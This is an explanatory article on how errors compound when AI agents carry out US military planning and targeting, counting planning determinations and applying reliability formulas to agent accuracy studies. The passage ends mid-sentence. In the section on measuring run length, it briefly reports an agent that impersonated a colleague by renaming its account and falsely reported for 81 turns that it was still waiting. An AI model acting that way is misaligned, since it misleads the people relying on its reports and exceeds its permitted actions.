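# How Errors Compound When AI Agents Carry Out Military Planning

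## How a military staff makes a plan, and what agents now do in it

Military planning turns a mission into orders that units can carry out. A commander decides, and a staff gathers the facts, works out the options and writes the documents. Modern armies follow a set procedure for this work, and almost every document draws on earlier ones, so a wrong number from the first morning can reappear in an order that a battalion receives a day later. The US armed forces have begun to hand parts of the work to agents. An agent is software that works through a task in many steps using a large language model, which is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own.

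Agents make mistakes, as officers do. The harm a mistake does depends on where in the procedure it occurs and how many later documents repeat it. The US Army's procedure is the easiest to study, because the United States publishes its planning doctrine and most public evidence about agents in planning is American.

### The seven steps from mission to order

The Army calls its planning procedure the military decision-making process, or MDMP. The Department of the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides it into seven steps, each with its own inputs and outputs. Staffs mostly take the steps in order, though they may return to an earlier one as they learn more. The Army has since published two editions of its field manual on planning, FM 5-0, in May 2022 and November 2024, but the sequence has not changed. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a lessons-learned paper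 on large-scale combat operations, lists both editions in its references and works through the same steps.

In a small mission, for example, a division might order one of its brigades, about 4,000 soldiers, to seize a bridge in 36 hours' time so that the rest of the division can cross the river behind it.

The first step, *receipt of mission*, begins when the brigade receives an order from the division or when its commander expects a mission. The staff alerts its members, collects maps and reference documents, and updates its running estimates. A running estimate is one section's continuing record of the facts and assumptions in its field. The logistics section keeps one on fuel, for example, and the intelligence section keeps one on the enemy. This step produces a timetable for the planning, the commander's initial guidance, and a first warning to the battalions.

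In an example from the Department of the Army, a staff officer records that the brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand and deduces that it can maneuver for only another 24 hours. The officer therefore recommends asking the headquarters above for 400,000 more gallons and drawing a limit of advance, a line on the map that no unit may pass, in case the fuel does not arrive. The fuel figure, the deduction and the position of the line are each a determination, meaning a single fact, judgment or choice on which a later product relies.

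*Mission analysis* starts with the division's order, the initial guidance and the running estimates. The staff works out which tasks the order assigns or implies, what limits apply, which facts it knows, what it has to assume, and what it still needs to find out. Meanwhile, the intelligence section studies the terrain, weather and enemy, and outlines what the enemy might do. The outputs are a mission statement, the commander's intent (a short account of the purpose and the desired end state), planning guidance, and criteria for judging the options later. For example, the brigade's mission might be to seize the bridge intact by 6 a.m. Its staff might assume that the bridge can bear a tank, and expect one enemy company to defend it with artillery some way behind.

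In *course of action development*, the staff uses those outputs to work out a few different ways of doing the job. One course of action, or COA, might be a direct attack along the main road. Another might be to send a battalion through a ford upstream to reach the bridge from behind. The staff compares the combat power of the two sides, generates options, arrays units against the likely enemy positions, refines the concept and assigns headquarters to control the units. It then records each COA as a written statement and a sketch.

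In *course of action analysis*, the staff war-games each COA from its statement and sketch, move and countermove, against the enemy that the intelligence section described. It can work across the battlefield in belts, follow one avenue of approach in depth, or box off a single critical area such as the bridge. The staff may discover that the ford needs engineers an hour before the battalion gets there. The outputs are corrected COAs, a list of the commander's decision points, and a table of who does what and when.

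In *course of action comparison*, the staff scores the options against the criteria from mission analysis, usually in a decision matrix, and recommends one. In *course of action approval*, the commander accepts, changes or rejects that recommendation and gives final guidance. In the last step, *orders production, dissemination and transition*, the staff turns the approved COA into a written order, sends it to the units and hands the plan over to the people who will run the operation.

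By then at least three things depend on the fuel figure: the request in the logistics annex, the line on the map overlay and the timing of the attack. If the brigade actually has 150,000 gallons, it can move for 18 hours at the same rate of use, and all three are wrong even if nobody has made a second mistake.

Real staffs also cut the procedure short. Harrell reports that in most of the Army's Warfighter Exercises, its large command-post exercises, divisions skip COA analysis and publish a plan that is still conceptual. Others try to develop and analyze COAs in a single meeting, which he thinks fails because the analysis requires finished COAs.

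### Orders, echelons and the planning clock

A staff often writes an operation plan well in advance. The plan becomes an operation order when someone with the authority directs its execution. The base order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Each annex gives the details on one subject, such as intelligence, artillery or supply. Annex M, for example, covers how the staff will assess progress.

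Staffs also issue two kinds of order that are shorter than the operation order. A warning order goes out before it and tells subordinate units enough to start preparing. A fragmentary order goes out later and changes only part of the operation order. In the cycle that Harrell describes, a division in combat issues fragmentary orders daily, so the plan soon consists of the original operation order and many later changes.

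The war game produces a table called the synchronization matrix. It typically lists units and functions down one side and time or phases along the other, and each cell holds what that unit does in that period. A reader can use it to check that the artillery fires before the infantry moves. Harrell wants a division's plans cell to fill in the matrix day by day. A separate cell for future operations then refines it into an execution matrix in blocks of about two hours, and units fight from that version.

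A division commands brigades, a brigade commands battalions, and a battalion commands companies. Each level is called an echelon. Every headquarters with a staff does its own planning, starting from the order it receives from above, so the brigade's last step produces the input for the battalions' first. The battalions can start before that order arrives, because warning orders let two or more echelons plan the same operation at nearly the same time. The Department of the Army calls this parallel planning. It means the battalions build on a plan the brigade may still change.

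Staffs accept that drawback because they are short of time. By a long-standing rule, a headquarters spends no more than one-third of the available time on its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates. The brigade therefore has 12 of the 36 hours before the attack on the bridge to complete all seven steps. Each battalion gets the remaining 24 hours, uses 8 and leaves 16 to its companies. Harrell thinks a properly manned division plans cell, for which the Army authorizes nine people, can complete the whole process in about two days. A tool that is supposed to save time understandably appeals to a staff that has only 12 hours.

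### Joint planning and targeting

When several services operate together, their planners use the joint planning process in Joint Publication 5-0. The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* records a December 2020 edition, which followed updates in 2015 and 2017. The process has seven steps that closely match the Army's seven. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* lists them as planning initiation, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, and plan or order development.

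Because the Army's first step is the receipt of a mission, units often do not start planning until they have one, according to *It's Time to Update the Military Decision-Making Process* (2020), a From the Green Notebook essay that urges the Army to adopt the joint wording. The Marine Corps has its own process, whose steps depend on each other in the same way. In the chart in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, the approved mission statement and the commander's intent are inputs to COA development, and the guidance and criteria for the war game are outputs.

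Joint Publication 3-60 describes the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases and runs alongside this planning. Suppose enemy guns can reach the bridge.

1. The commander sets the objective and the guidance: the guns must not be able to fire on the crossing.
2. Analysts develop and prioritize targets, which here means finding the battery and establishing that it is one.
3. Planners analyze capabilities, that is, which weapon would have the desired effect and what else it might hit.
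4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. The assigned unit plans its mission and attacks.
6. Analysts assess the result, which may send the battery back onto the target list.

Harrell wants a division to issue warning orders early enough for targeting staff to request effects 72 to 96 hours before execution. That is at least twice the brigade's 36 hours, so the division would have to guess how the fight would go and request aircraft over the bridge before the brigade began to plan.

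### What an agent is

A language model by itself answers a prompt once. An agent runs the model in a loop. The surrounding software supplies a goal and a set of tools, such as a document search, a map database or a fuel calculator. The model outputs a choice of tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far, and the model uses the longer text to output its next choice. The loop ends when the model outputs the finished product. From the second pass onward, the agent works partly from its own earlier output, including any errors in it.

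Several agents can divide the labor as staff sections do. One drafts the enemy estimate from intelligence reports, another uses that estimate to draft courses of action, a third plays the war game, and a fourth writes the order. The fourth agent may never receive the intelligence reports, so unless the designers give it a way to check the estimate, a wrong enemy position there goes into the order as a fact.

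Scale AI, which builds such systems for the Pentagon, favors this arrangement. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's blog, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe teams of specialized agents that use different tools on different parts of a problem. They write that under the present process, an operational plan takes two years and is often obsolete by the time it is in print. Their planning agents would run thousands of simulations overnight to test COAs. The post is a vendor's pitch, and it describes those agents in the future tense.

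### What is in use in October 2026

The platform most clearly in service is GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform for the whole department. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has rolled it out and mandated its use, and that a task force under two captains has placed technical experts in operational units to help them work it into their routines. Some staff officers very likely draft annexes with it. But the mandate is little evidence of how much of any order comes from the platform, and a general-purpose assistant is very different from a chain of agents that runs the MDMP.

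Thunderforge is closer to that. This program of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, applies agents to planning and simulation. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an item from the trade outlet Breaking Defense, reports that the technology is deployed at US Pacific Command and US European Command. It also reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups.

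That figure is best treated as a vendor's claim for now, because it comes from an item largely about a new eBook from Scale AI. The item credits the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and gives neither the number of teams nor the method for judging quality. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only one of the seven steps, and it describes teams of people using an AI tool, not agents working alone. In January, Tadross and Jonker were still writing about Thunderforge's planning agents as a future development, so it is also unclear which functions the two commands have received.

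Agent Network is newer and, on the public evidence, less mature. When the Pentagon unveiled it on June 25, 2026, as the second of seven projects under its AI Acceleration Strategy, it had yet to go through testing and operational evaluation. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* names the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office as the lead and the Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners. It lists military decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds".

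Officials promise that humans will keep authority over every targeting decision, but concerns about the agents' power and governance persist (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). One reason for concern is that a commander who approves an option also approves every determination it rests on, and an option produced in seconds may rest on dozens that no person has looked at.

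Less is publicly known outside these programs. The Air Force has compared AI tools with human staffs in its DASH experiments. When CBS News published *How the military is using AI in war*, the Pentagon had not disclosed exactly how it was using AI in the US operation against Iran. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told the network that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day. This is one outside expert's estimate, and it concerns targeting more than planning. At that volume, errors in 1% of targets would mean about ten a day.

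The plan for the bridge is small by comparison, but it still requires working out many things, including the gallons of fuel, the depth of the ford, the strength of the enemy company, and the hour at which the engineers arrive. A competent staff will get most of them right, and a good agent may too. But the attack depends on many of them being right at once, so the whole plan can still be wrong even if each step is usually right.

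## Counting the steps and hours in a staff procedure

The chance that the bridge plan contains a mistake depends on how many steps the staff has to get right. The same plan can have 48, 300 or 600 steps, depending on what one counts as a step.

### Sub-steps, determinations and tool calls

The simplest method is to count the actions that doctrine lists under each of the seven steps. COA development has about six, from comparing combat power to recording the result. Mission analysis has more, and *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), a test of how well language models do this step, divides the joint version into twelve. If the other six steps average roughly six each, the total is about 48 sub-steps.

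A more exact figure would add little, because it would mostly reflect how the Army organizes its manuals. The seven main steps are stable and appear in the same order in the U.S. Army's 1997 staff manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*. But an old newsletter from the Center for Army Lessons Learned also describes the work as a four-step "estimate of the situation", in which COA analysis and comparison are a single step. *Tactical Command and Control Process* (Fallesen, Lussier and Michel, 1992) drew on years of watching Army staffs and concluded that no fixed sequence suits every situation. Sub-steps also differ in size, since assigning headquarters may take three choices and working out the tasks in a division's order may take thirty.

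Determinations are more uniform. The rule for counting them is to split a statement until each part can be right or wrong by itself. "Seize the bridge intact by 6 a.m." contains three determinations, because the staff could get the bridge, the condition or the hour wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues apply the same rule to their grading lists, splitting an instruction to protect infrastructure and deter sabotage into two items.

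Engineers who build agents often count tool calls because the software logs them automatically, but calls do not correspond one-to-one with determinations. A single call that opens the division's order may supply twenty facts, while finding the travel time to the ford may take four calls: one each for the map, the road distance, the vehicles' speed and the calculator.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to measure the length of an agent's run, including tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), clock time, changes to outside systems, and the number of agents taking part. It describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, through a company chat, where some software was stored, and then install it. The agent renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was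 still waiting. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, and the damage came from the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent.

The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on the unit being counted. Suppose the bridge plan has 48 sub-steps and 300 determinations, and an agent makes two tool calls per determination on average, or 600 in all. An agent that is 99% accurate would make about half an error per plan on average if the unit is the sub-step, three if it is the determination, and six if it is the tool call. Three wrong determinations in three different sub-steps are an error rate of 1% per determination, about 6% per sub-step and 0.5% per tool call.

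The determination is the best of these units for estimating risk because it is what later products use, an expert can usually mark it right or wrong, and the number of determinations stays the same whether an officer or an agent does the work.

### The example brigade plan

In the illustrative plan below, the staff of the brigade at the bridge makes 300 determinations. Each counts once, where the staff first makes it, so copying the fuel figure into an annex does not add to the total.

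| Step | Determinations | What the bridge staff works out |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | 10 | Time available, planning timetable, whom to alert |
| Mission analysis | 110 | Tasks, limits, enemy strength, depth of the ford, load the bridge can bear |
| COA development | 40 | Units, tasks, routes and times, about 20 for each of two COAs |
| COA analysis | 70 | What each staff function does at each critical event |
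| COA comparison | 10 | Scores for two COAs on five criteria |
| COA approval | 10 | The choice, the commander's changes, the risks accepted |
| Orders production | 50 | Details that first appear in the order, such as radio frequencies and supply points |
| **Total** | **300** | |

Only the 110 is based on data. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for the ten scenarios in *MA-Bench*, about 126 per scenario, with a range from 74 to 170. Some items describe mistakes to avoid, such as presenting a moderately confident judgment as a confirmed fact. The tested models made about four of these mistakes per brief, or 26% to 28% of the ones they could have made, so a scenario must include about 15 such items, or 12% of its total. That leaves about 110 things a good brief should get right.

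This reference point is rough and could be off in either direction. The scenarios are joint operations involving United Nations vetoes and legal annexes, and a brigade planning to take a bridge has fewer issues to consider. However, the experts left out anything that a model could satisfy by copying obvious text. A brigade's plan contains a lot of this material, such as grid references, unit names and phase lines, and an agent can copy it wrongly.

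The other six numbers are assumptions, but a total in the hundreds is realistic. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) write in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* that a typical plan for a brigade-sized attack may include hundreds of significant tasks. Since each task needs at least a unit, a place and a time, 300 determinations is probably low for a full plan.

According to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook, units short of planning time often omit steps. This shortens the work but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of things that have to be right. If a brigade skips its war game, the order must still give the time the engineers are due at the ford, so somebody guesses it instead of working it out.

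### How branching multiplies the work

The staff tests each of its two COAs against one enemy COA at five critical events, the moments on which the plan depends, such as the crossing of the ford. At each event, it determines what each of seven staff functions is doing: intelligence, maneuver, artillery, engineers, air defense, supply and communications. COA analysis therefore requires 70 determinations (2 × 1 × 5 × 7).

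2 COAs × 1 enemy COA × 5 events × 7 functions = 70

Because the factors multiply, small additions raise the count sharply. A second enemy COA raises the 70 determinations to 140, and a third COA for the brigade raises them to 210. A thorough war game also has more than one move per event. In an example from Ground and colleagues, when one side fires its artillery, the other tries to locate the guns and fire back, so the first side must either move its guns or be ready to hit the enemy's. If the staff works out an action, a reaction and a counteraction every time, 210 becomes 630. The third COA also adds 20 determinations in COA development and five scores in the comparison. The whole plan for the same bridge then has 885 determinations instead of 300.

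No brigade staff can do all this in 12 hours, so people prune by testing only the enemy's most likely COA or dropping a weak option early. Agents have much less reason to prune, which is the appeal of the thousands of overnight simulations that Tadross and Jonker promise. More branches let a commander see more of what could go wrong, but they also contain more determinations that no officer has time to read.

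When the commander picks one of the two COAs, about 55 determinations drop out and don't reach the order: 20 from developing the rejected option and 35 from war-gaming it. A mistake among them does harm only if it changed the choice, for example by making the ford look slower than the road. They still count toward the example's 300 because that can happen, but mistakes in them are less dangerous than mistakes in the determinations the battalions will act on.

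### The longest chain

The 300 determinations do not stand in a single line. Many are independent of each other, and the radio frequencies have nothing to do with the depth of the ford. Others form chains, in which each link needs the one before it. One chain in the bridge plan runs like this:

1. The ford is one meter deep.
2. Armored carriers can cross it.
3. The mechanized battalion can therefore take that route.
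4. From that battalion's position, the route to the bridge is 24 kilometers.
5. At night the battalion needs three hours for it.
6. To reach the bridge by 5:30 a.m., it must leave at 2:30.
7. It will be at the ford at 4:00.
8. The engineers must be there an hour earlier, at 3:00.
9. They must leave at 1:30.
10. The commander has to decide by 1:00 whether to use the ford.
11. Scouts must report on the ford by 12:30.
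12. The scouts must set out at 11 p.m.

This chain has 12 links, though the plan may contain a longer one. If the ford is two meters deep and the carriers cannot cross, the other eleven links are wrong or pointless, even though every calculation in them is correct. A wrong departure time for the scouts, at the end of the chain, spoils much less of the plan.

The total of 300 is the number of chances to make a mistake. The longest chain has 12 links, which limits both how far one mistake can spread down a line and how fast a large team can work. Twenty agents can look up twenty independent facts at once, but they cannot work out when the engineers must leave until they know when the battalion will arrive.

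A real chain would be longer at both ends. The depth of the ford may come from a division report that relied on an old survey, and the battalion bases its own plan on the times in the brigade's order. Chains also don't follow the order of a manual's chapters. Fallesen and colleagues note that synchronization, deception and contingency planning may happen at the same time, so a chain can pass back and forth between them.

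### One target and a day's targets

The count for targeting the enemy gun battery that can reach the bridge is shorter, and is also illustrative. The commander's objective and guidance account for two determinations, which apply to every target on the list. Analysts then make ten about the battery, including its position, its type, whether it is still there, and whether a hospital is nearby. Choosing a weapon and estimating its effects takes five more. The commander's decision and the assignment of forces take three, the attacking unit's planning takes seven, and the assessment after the attack takes five. The total is 30 determinations for the battery, plus the two it shares with the other targets.

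A day's list is therefore large even for a single brigade. According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), the 197th Infantry Brigade received 28 close air support sorties, plus heavy artillery and rocket support, to seize one airfield in Operation Desert Storm in 1991. If each sortie had its own target, the list would contain 28 × 30 + 2 = 842 determinations, nearly three times as many as in the example brigade plan. Mark Montgomery estimated a thousand potential targets a day in the operation against Iran. At that rate, analysts would make 10,000 determinations a day just to develop the targets, and the military would make 30,000 if every target went through the whole cycle.

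The two counts overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Targeting is "an integral part of the planning process", according to the 1996 Army manual that the article quotes, and the position of the guns is already one of the 110 determinations in the brigade's mission analysis.

A target list also differs from the bridge plan in having many separate entries, each of which depends on only a few steps. A wrong position for one battery leaves the other 27 targets as they were, so scattered errors produce a few bad targets in a mostly good list. In the bridge plan, a single early error can upset the whole attack. An error in something the targets share can still affect the whole list. If the guidance gives the wrong boundary for the area around the bridge where aircraft may not bomb, all 28 targets are affected.

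### Elapsed hours, person-hours and staff size

People use three different figures to describe how long planning takes. Elapsed hours are the time from the arrival of the order to the finished plan. Person-hours are the total working time of everyone involved. Staff size is the number of people involved, and multiplying it by elapsed hours gives only a rough estimate of person-hours.

Published figures are sparse, and most sources give only one or two of the three.

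| Work | Elapsed time | People | Person-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brigade synchronization matrix | 3–4 hours | 4–5 officers | about 16 | Observers' estimate in Ground and colleagues |
| One brigade operation order, with AI tools | about 23 hours | not given | not given | Modern War Institute |
| Whole MDMP in a division plans cell | about 2 days | 9 authorized | about 216 | Harrell; person-hours assume 12-hour shifts |
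| Small-unit planning in Army courses | 4–8 hours | not given | not given | Center for Army Lessons Learned |
| Small-unit planning under time pressure | 1–2 hours | not given | not given | Center for Army Lessons Learned |
| Example brigade plan | 12 hours | 11–12 without a break | about 137 | Illustration, worked out below |

The 23 hours come from an article for the Modern War Institute by three officers of the 101st Airborne Division, whose brigade wrote three orders at that pace in an exercise. The brigade kept to the one-third rule, which requires 69 hours in total when planning takes 23. At the bridge, the division has allowed only 36 hours, so a brigade working at the same pace would leave its battalions 13 hours instead of the 24 the rule calls for. The Center for Army Lessons Learned figures are for lieutenants and sergeants in class, where they have several times the planning time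 they may get in the field.

The synchronization matrix is the most useful row because it has all three figures. Ground and colleagues obtained them while comparing human staffs with CADET, an older planning program. The figures are estimates from experienced observers of planning exercises, not timings of the officers. The observers estimated that such a matrix usually takes four or five people three or four hours, or 12 to 20 person-hours.

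In the example brigade plan, the war game of one COA has 35 determinations. If that takes 16 person-hours, each determination takes about 27 person-minutes on average. At the same rate, all 300 would take about 137 person-hours. The actual times vary a great deal, since reading a fuel gauge takes a minute and estimating the enemy's strength can take a morning, but the average is good enough to show why the three figures differ.

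One officer working alone would need 137 hours, or nearly six days without sleep. Eleven or twelve officers could finish in the 12 hours available if none of them had to wait. But 137 officers could not finish in one hour, because the longest sequence of dependent steps has 12. At 27 minutes each, those steps take about five and a half hours however many officers there are. Past a certain size, adding officers gets more done only if there are more branches to explore.

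Waiting adds hours to a staff procedure even though no work gets done. Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1* describes a hypothetical division that loses half its bridging equipment in the middle of a river crossing. The commander needs a new plan at once, but the next meeting to develop courses of action is three hours away and the next order is not due for another 14 hours. An agent that drafted a new course of action in two minutes would save very little time if the draft had to wait for that meeting.

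A staff's authorized size can also mislead. The division plans cell has nine authorized posts, but another Small Wars Journal article describes division staffs that struggle to fill theirs. At battalion level, *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) finds that inexperience typically leaves planning to one primary planner, who concentrates on movement and maneuver. In the eight hours each battalion has for the bridge, one person can work through about 17 determinations at the war-game rate. Even a plan much smaller than the brigade's would contain many more, so most would get a brief look at best.

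Person-hours are the best of the three figures for judging how demanding a task is. Elapsed time depends more on meetings and sleep, and for an agent it depends mostly on computer speed.

### Why an agent's run is longer than its task

Counting an agent's work from its logs is also harder because agents repeat themselves. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of the actual run. In their illustration, repeated failures turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. A run would reach that length if each operation succeeded one time in four and the agent kept trying.

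Even a much better agent produces a long log. Suppose the bridge plan requires 600 successful tool calls and one call in five fails, perhaps because a search finds nothing or the map database rejects the request. The agent then makes about 750 calls. If its war game shows that the ford is unusable, it returns to the start of COA development and redoes 110 determinations, which takes another 220 successful calls, or about 275 including failures. The run now has about 1,025 calls, but the plan still has 300 determinations.

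Some of these repeats carry their own risk. In ordinary software, a second attempt is usually an exact copy of the first, so the receiving system can recognize and ignore it. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes the request afresh each time, and the new version may differ. They also note that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it has completed, including payments. In a headquarters, the equivalent would be sending the battalions a second warning order with a different departure time.

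Long runs also distort error rates measured per call. If both agents' finished bridge plans have three wrong determinations, the agent that needed 600 calls made one error per 200 calls, and the agent that needed 1,025 made one per 342. The second agent looks more accurate, although the plans are equally bad and it had more trouble writing its own. Dividing the errors by the 300 determinations the plan requires gives 1% for both.

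## How errors multiply from step to step

An agent that is right on each determination 99% of the time would produce a bridge plan without mistakes only about one time in twenty, because all 300 determinations must be right.

Let p be the per-step accuracy, the probability that one determination is correct given correct inputs. At 99%, the chance that the first two determinations are both right is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. Each further determination multiplies the result by 0.99 again, so for n determinations the chance is:

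P(no errors) = p^n

If an agent completes each of the 300 steps in the example brigade plan with 99% accuracy, the chance of an error-free plan is about 5% (0.99^300). Per-step accuracy of 99.9% raises that chance to 74%, and 99.99% raises it to 97%. A commander who wants a 90% chance of an error-free plan needs per-step accuracy of about 99.965%, or roughly one mistake in every nine or ten plans.

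Shorter pieces of work are much more likely to be free of error at the same accuracy. If each determination is 99% accurate, the 12-link chain that starts with the depth of the ford has an 89% chance of being right. Each target on the brigade's list depends on 32 determinations, so about 20 of the 28 targets would be free of error, but the chance that all 842 determinations behind the list are right is only about 1 in 4,700. At 99.9% accuracy, the expanded bridge plan of 885 determinations has a 41% chance of being free of error, compared with 74% before it was expanded.

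All these figures assume that every determination is equally likely to be right, that a mistake in one does not change the odds for the next, and that nobody corrects mistakes.

### How long a plan can be

The same formula gives the longest plan that an agent can complete with a chosen chance of success, s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance at 99% accuracy, n is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 determinations.

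| Per-step accuracy | Bridge plans without errors | Length at a 50% chance of no errors | Length at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% | 34 | 5 |
| 99% | 5% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 74% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.965% | 90% | 1,980 | 300 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

A small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length because it can be a large cut in the error rate. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly the negative of the error rate, so halving the error rate about doubles the length. For an even chance of making no errors, going from 90% to 91% accuracy adds less than one determination to the length, going from 98% to 99% adds about 35, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600.

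*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this result to explain why progress can look slower than it is. Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the feasible length, and raising it to 99.75% doubles the length again. The second gain is half the size of the first on a chart of test scores, even though it adds twice as many steps.

### Accuracy that falls during a run

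Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the main test, the models had to answer directly, without writing out any working.

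All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have about a 50% chance. Qwen3-32B started well above that accuracy, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way.

Accuracy could have fallen because the model had more text to read or because that text contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no wrong answers in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame this and were nearly perfect on an error-free record. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy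 fell even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

These effects harm the bridge plan in different ways. If accuracy falls as a plan gets longer, fewer plans are free of error. Suppose an agent's accuracy starts at 99.9% and declines steadily to 99% by the last of the 300 determinations. Its chance of producing an error-free plan is then 19%, instead of the 74% it would have if its accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it makes faulty plans worse but does not change the share of error-free plans.

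When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped models that answer directly. That works in the adding task because each turn needs only the last total. A planning agent can't discard earlier turns as easily, because it may need a figure such as the depth of the ford again when the route changes. When told to recheck the total at every turn, some models did better at first but ran out of room for text sooner, while others made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

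In another test, the models received many words at once and could reason before answering. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least an 80% chance of the right total, while Claude-4 Sonnet managed 432. By the formula above, these results imply about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per number. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had therefore already reached the accuracy at which 97% of bridge plans would be free of error, but on a task that only required looking up and adding small numbers. Judging the strength of an enemy company is harder, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for real work.

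### Mistakes that cluster in the same runs

The evidence that one mistake leads to another is less clear on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests and looked for cases where the agent repeated or built on its earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores.

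Wang and colleagues collect further figures from other studies. An early coding agent that ran on GPT-4 eventually got 90.5% of its edits to work, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may arise because difficult files make both the first failure and the next one more likely. Repeated runs of the same model on the same task reduce this problem. In those runs, a tool call that departed from the usual path was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would too.

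Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Beyond pass@1* that long tasks fail more often than independent errors would predict. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. In the standard agent loop, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

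The numbers from Khanal and colleagues only partly support their conclusion. They treat a long task as about four short ones, so a model that succeeds on 75.8% of short tasks should succeed on 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones. They cite one that succeeded on only 22.2%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better than predicted, and the average was 50.5% against a prediction of about 46%. Medium tasks, which they treat as two short ones, fit their claim better, with six of the ten models below the prediction. The multiples of two and four are also rough guesses. If a long task is equivalent to six short ones, all ten models did better than predicted.

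The type of work mattered more than the length of the task. On a score that gives partial credit for finished subtasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, web research fell from 0.80 to 0.63, and document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Staff work includes a lot of document processing, such as merging reports and extracting tasks from an order, so the small drop is mildly encouraging. But the models missed about a quarter of the credit even on the shortest document tasks. The study left out the leading proprietary models, which Khanal and colleagues expect to be more reliable.

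If average accuracy stays the same, clustered errors make p^n too pessimistic, which is a further problem with the argument that they make it too optimistic. Mistakes concentrated in a few plans leave more of the other plans free of errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves a version of this and tests it in ALFWorld, where every step has an exact label. In both models tested, a correct step made further correct steps more likely, so multiplying the average accuracies underestimated the chance of an unbroken run at every length beyond a few steps. The paper also looked for the effect in four other conditions and found a small one in only one of them, so its size in a planning agent is unknown.

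Many more plans can be free of error when mistakes cluster than when they are independent. Suppose an agent averages 99% accuracy across many bridge plans. In nine plans out of ten it stays on track and is 99.9% accurate, and in the tenth it goes off track and is only 90.9% accurate. The average is still three mistakes per plan, but 67% of the plans are free of error, compared with 5% if mistakes are independent, and the tenth plan contains about 27 mistakes.

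*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that an agent's run tends either to go well or to derail completely, rather than to accumulate errors steadily. It describes independent compounding as "a useful null model", a baseline to compare results with, and not as a confirmed law. In Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business for long periods, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses showed no clear link to the model running out of room for text. According to the survey, nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers them, and no general theory explains how agents fail on long tasks.

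A good record therefore gives a headquarters only weak evidence about the next plan. An agent that derails in one plan out of ten would still produce nine sound plans in a row 39% of the time.

### What happens when an agent repairs its mistakes

The formula p^n counts a plan as lost from the first mistake onward. In practice an agent may notice that the ford is too deep for the carriers and go back to correct the route. Wang and colleagues describe a simple model that allows for this. At any moment, a run is in one of three states:

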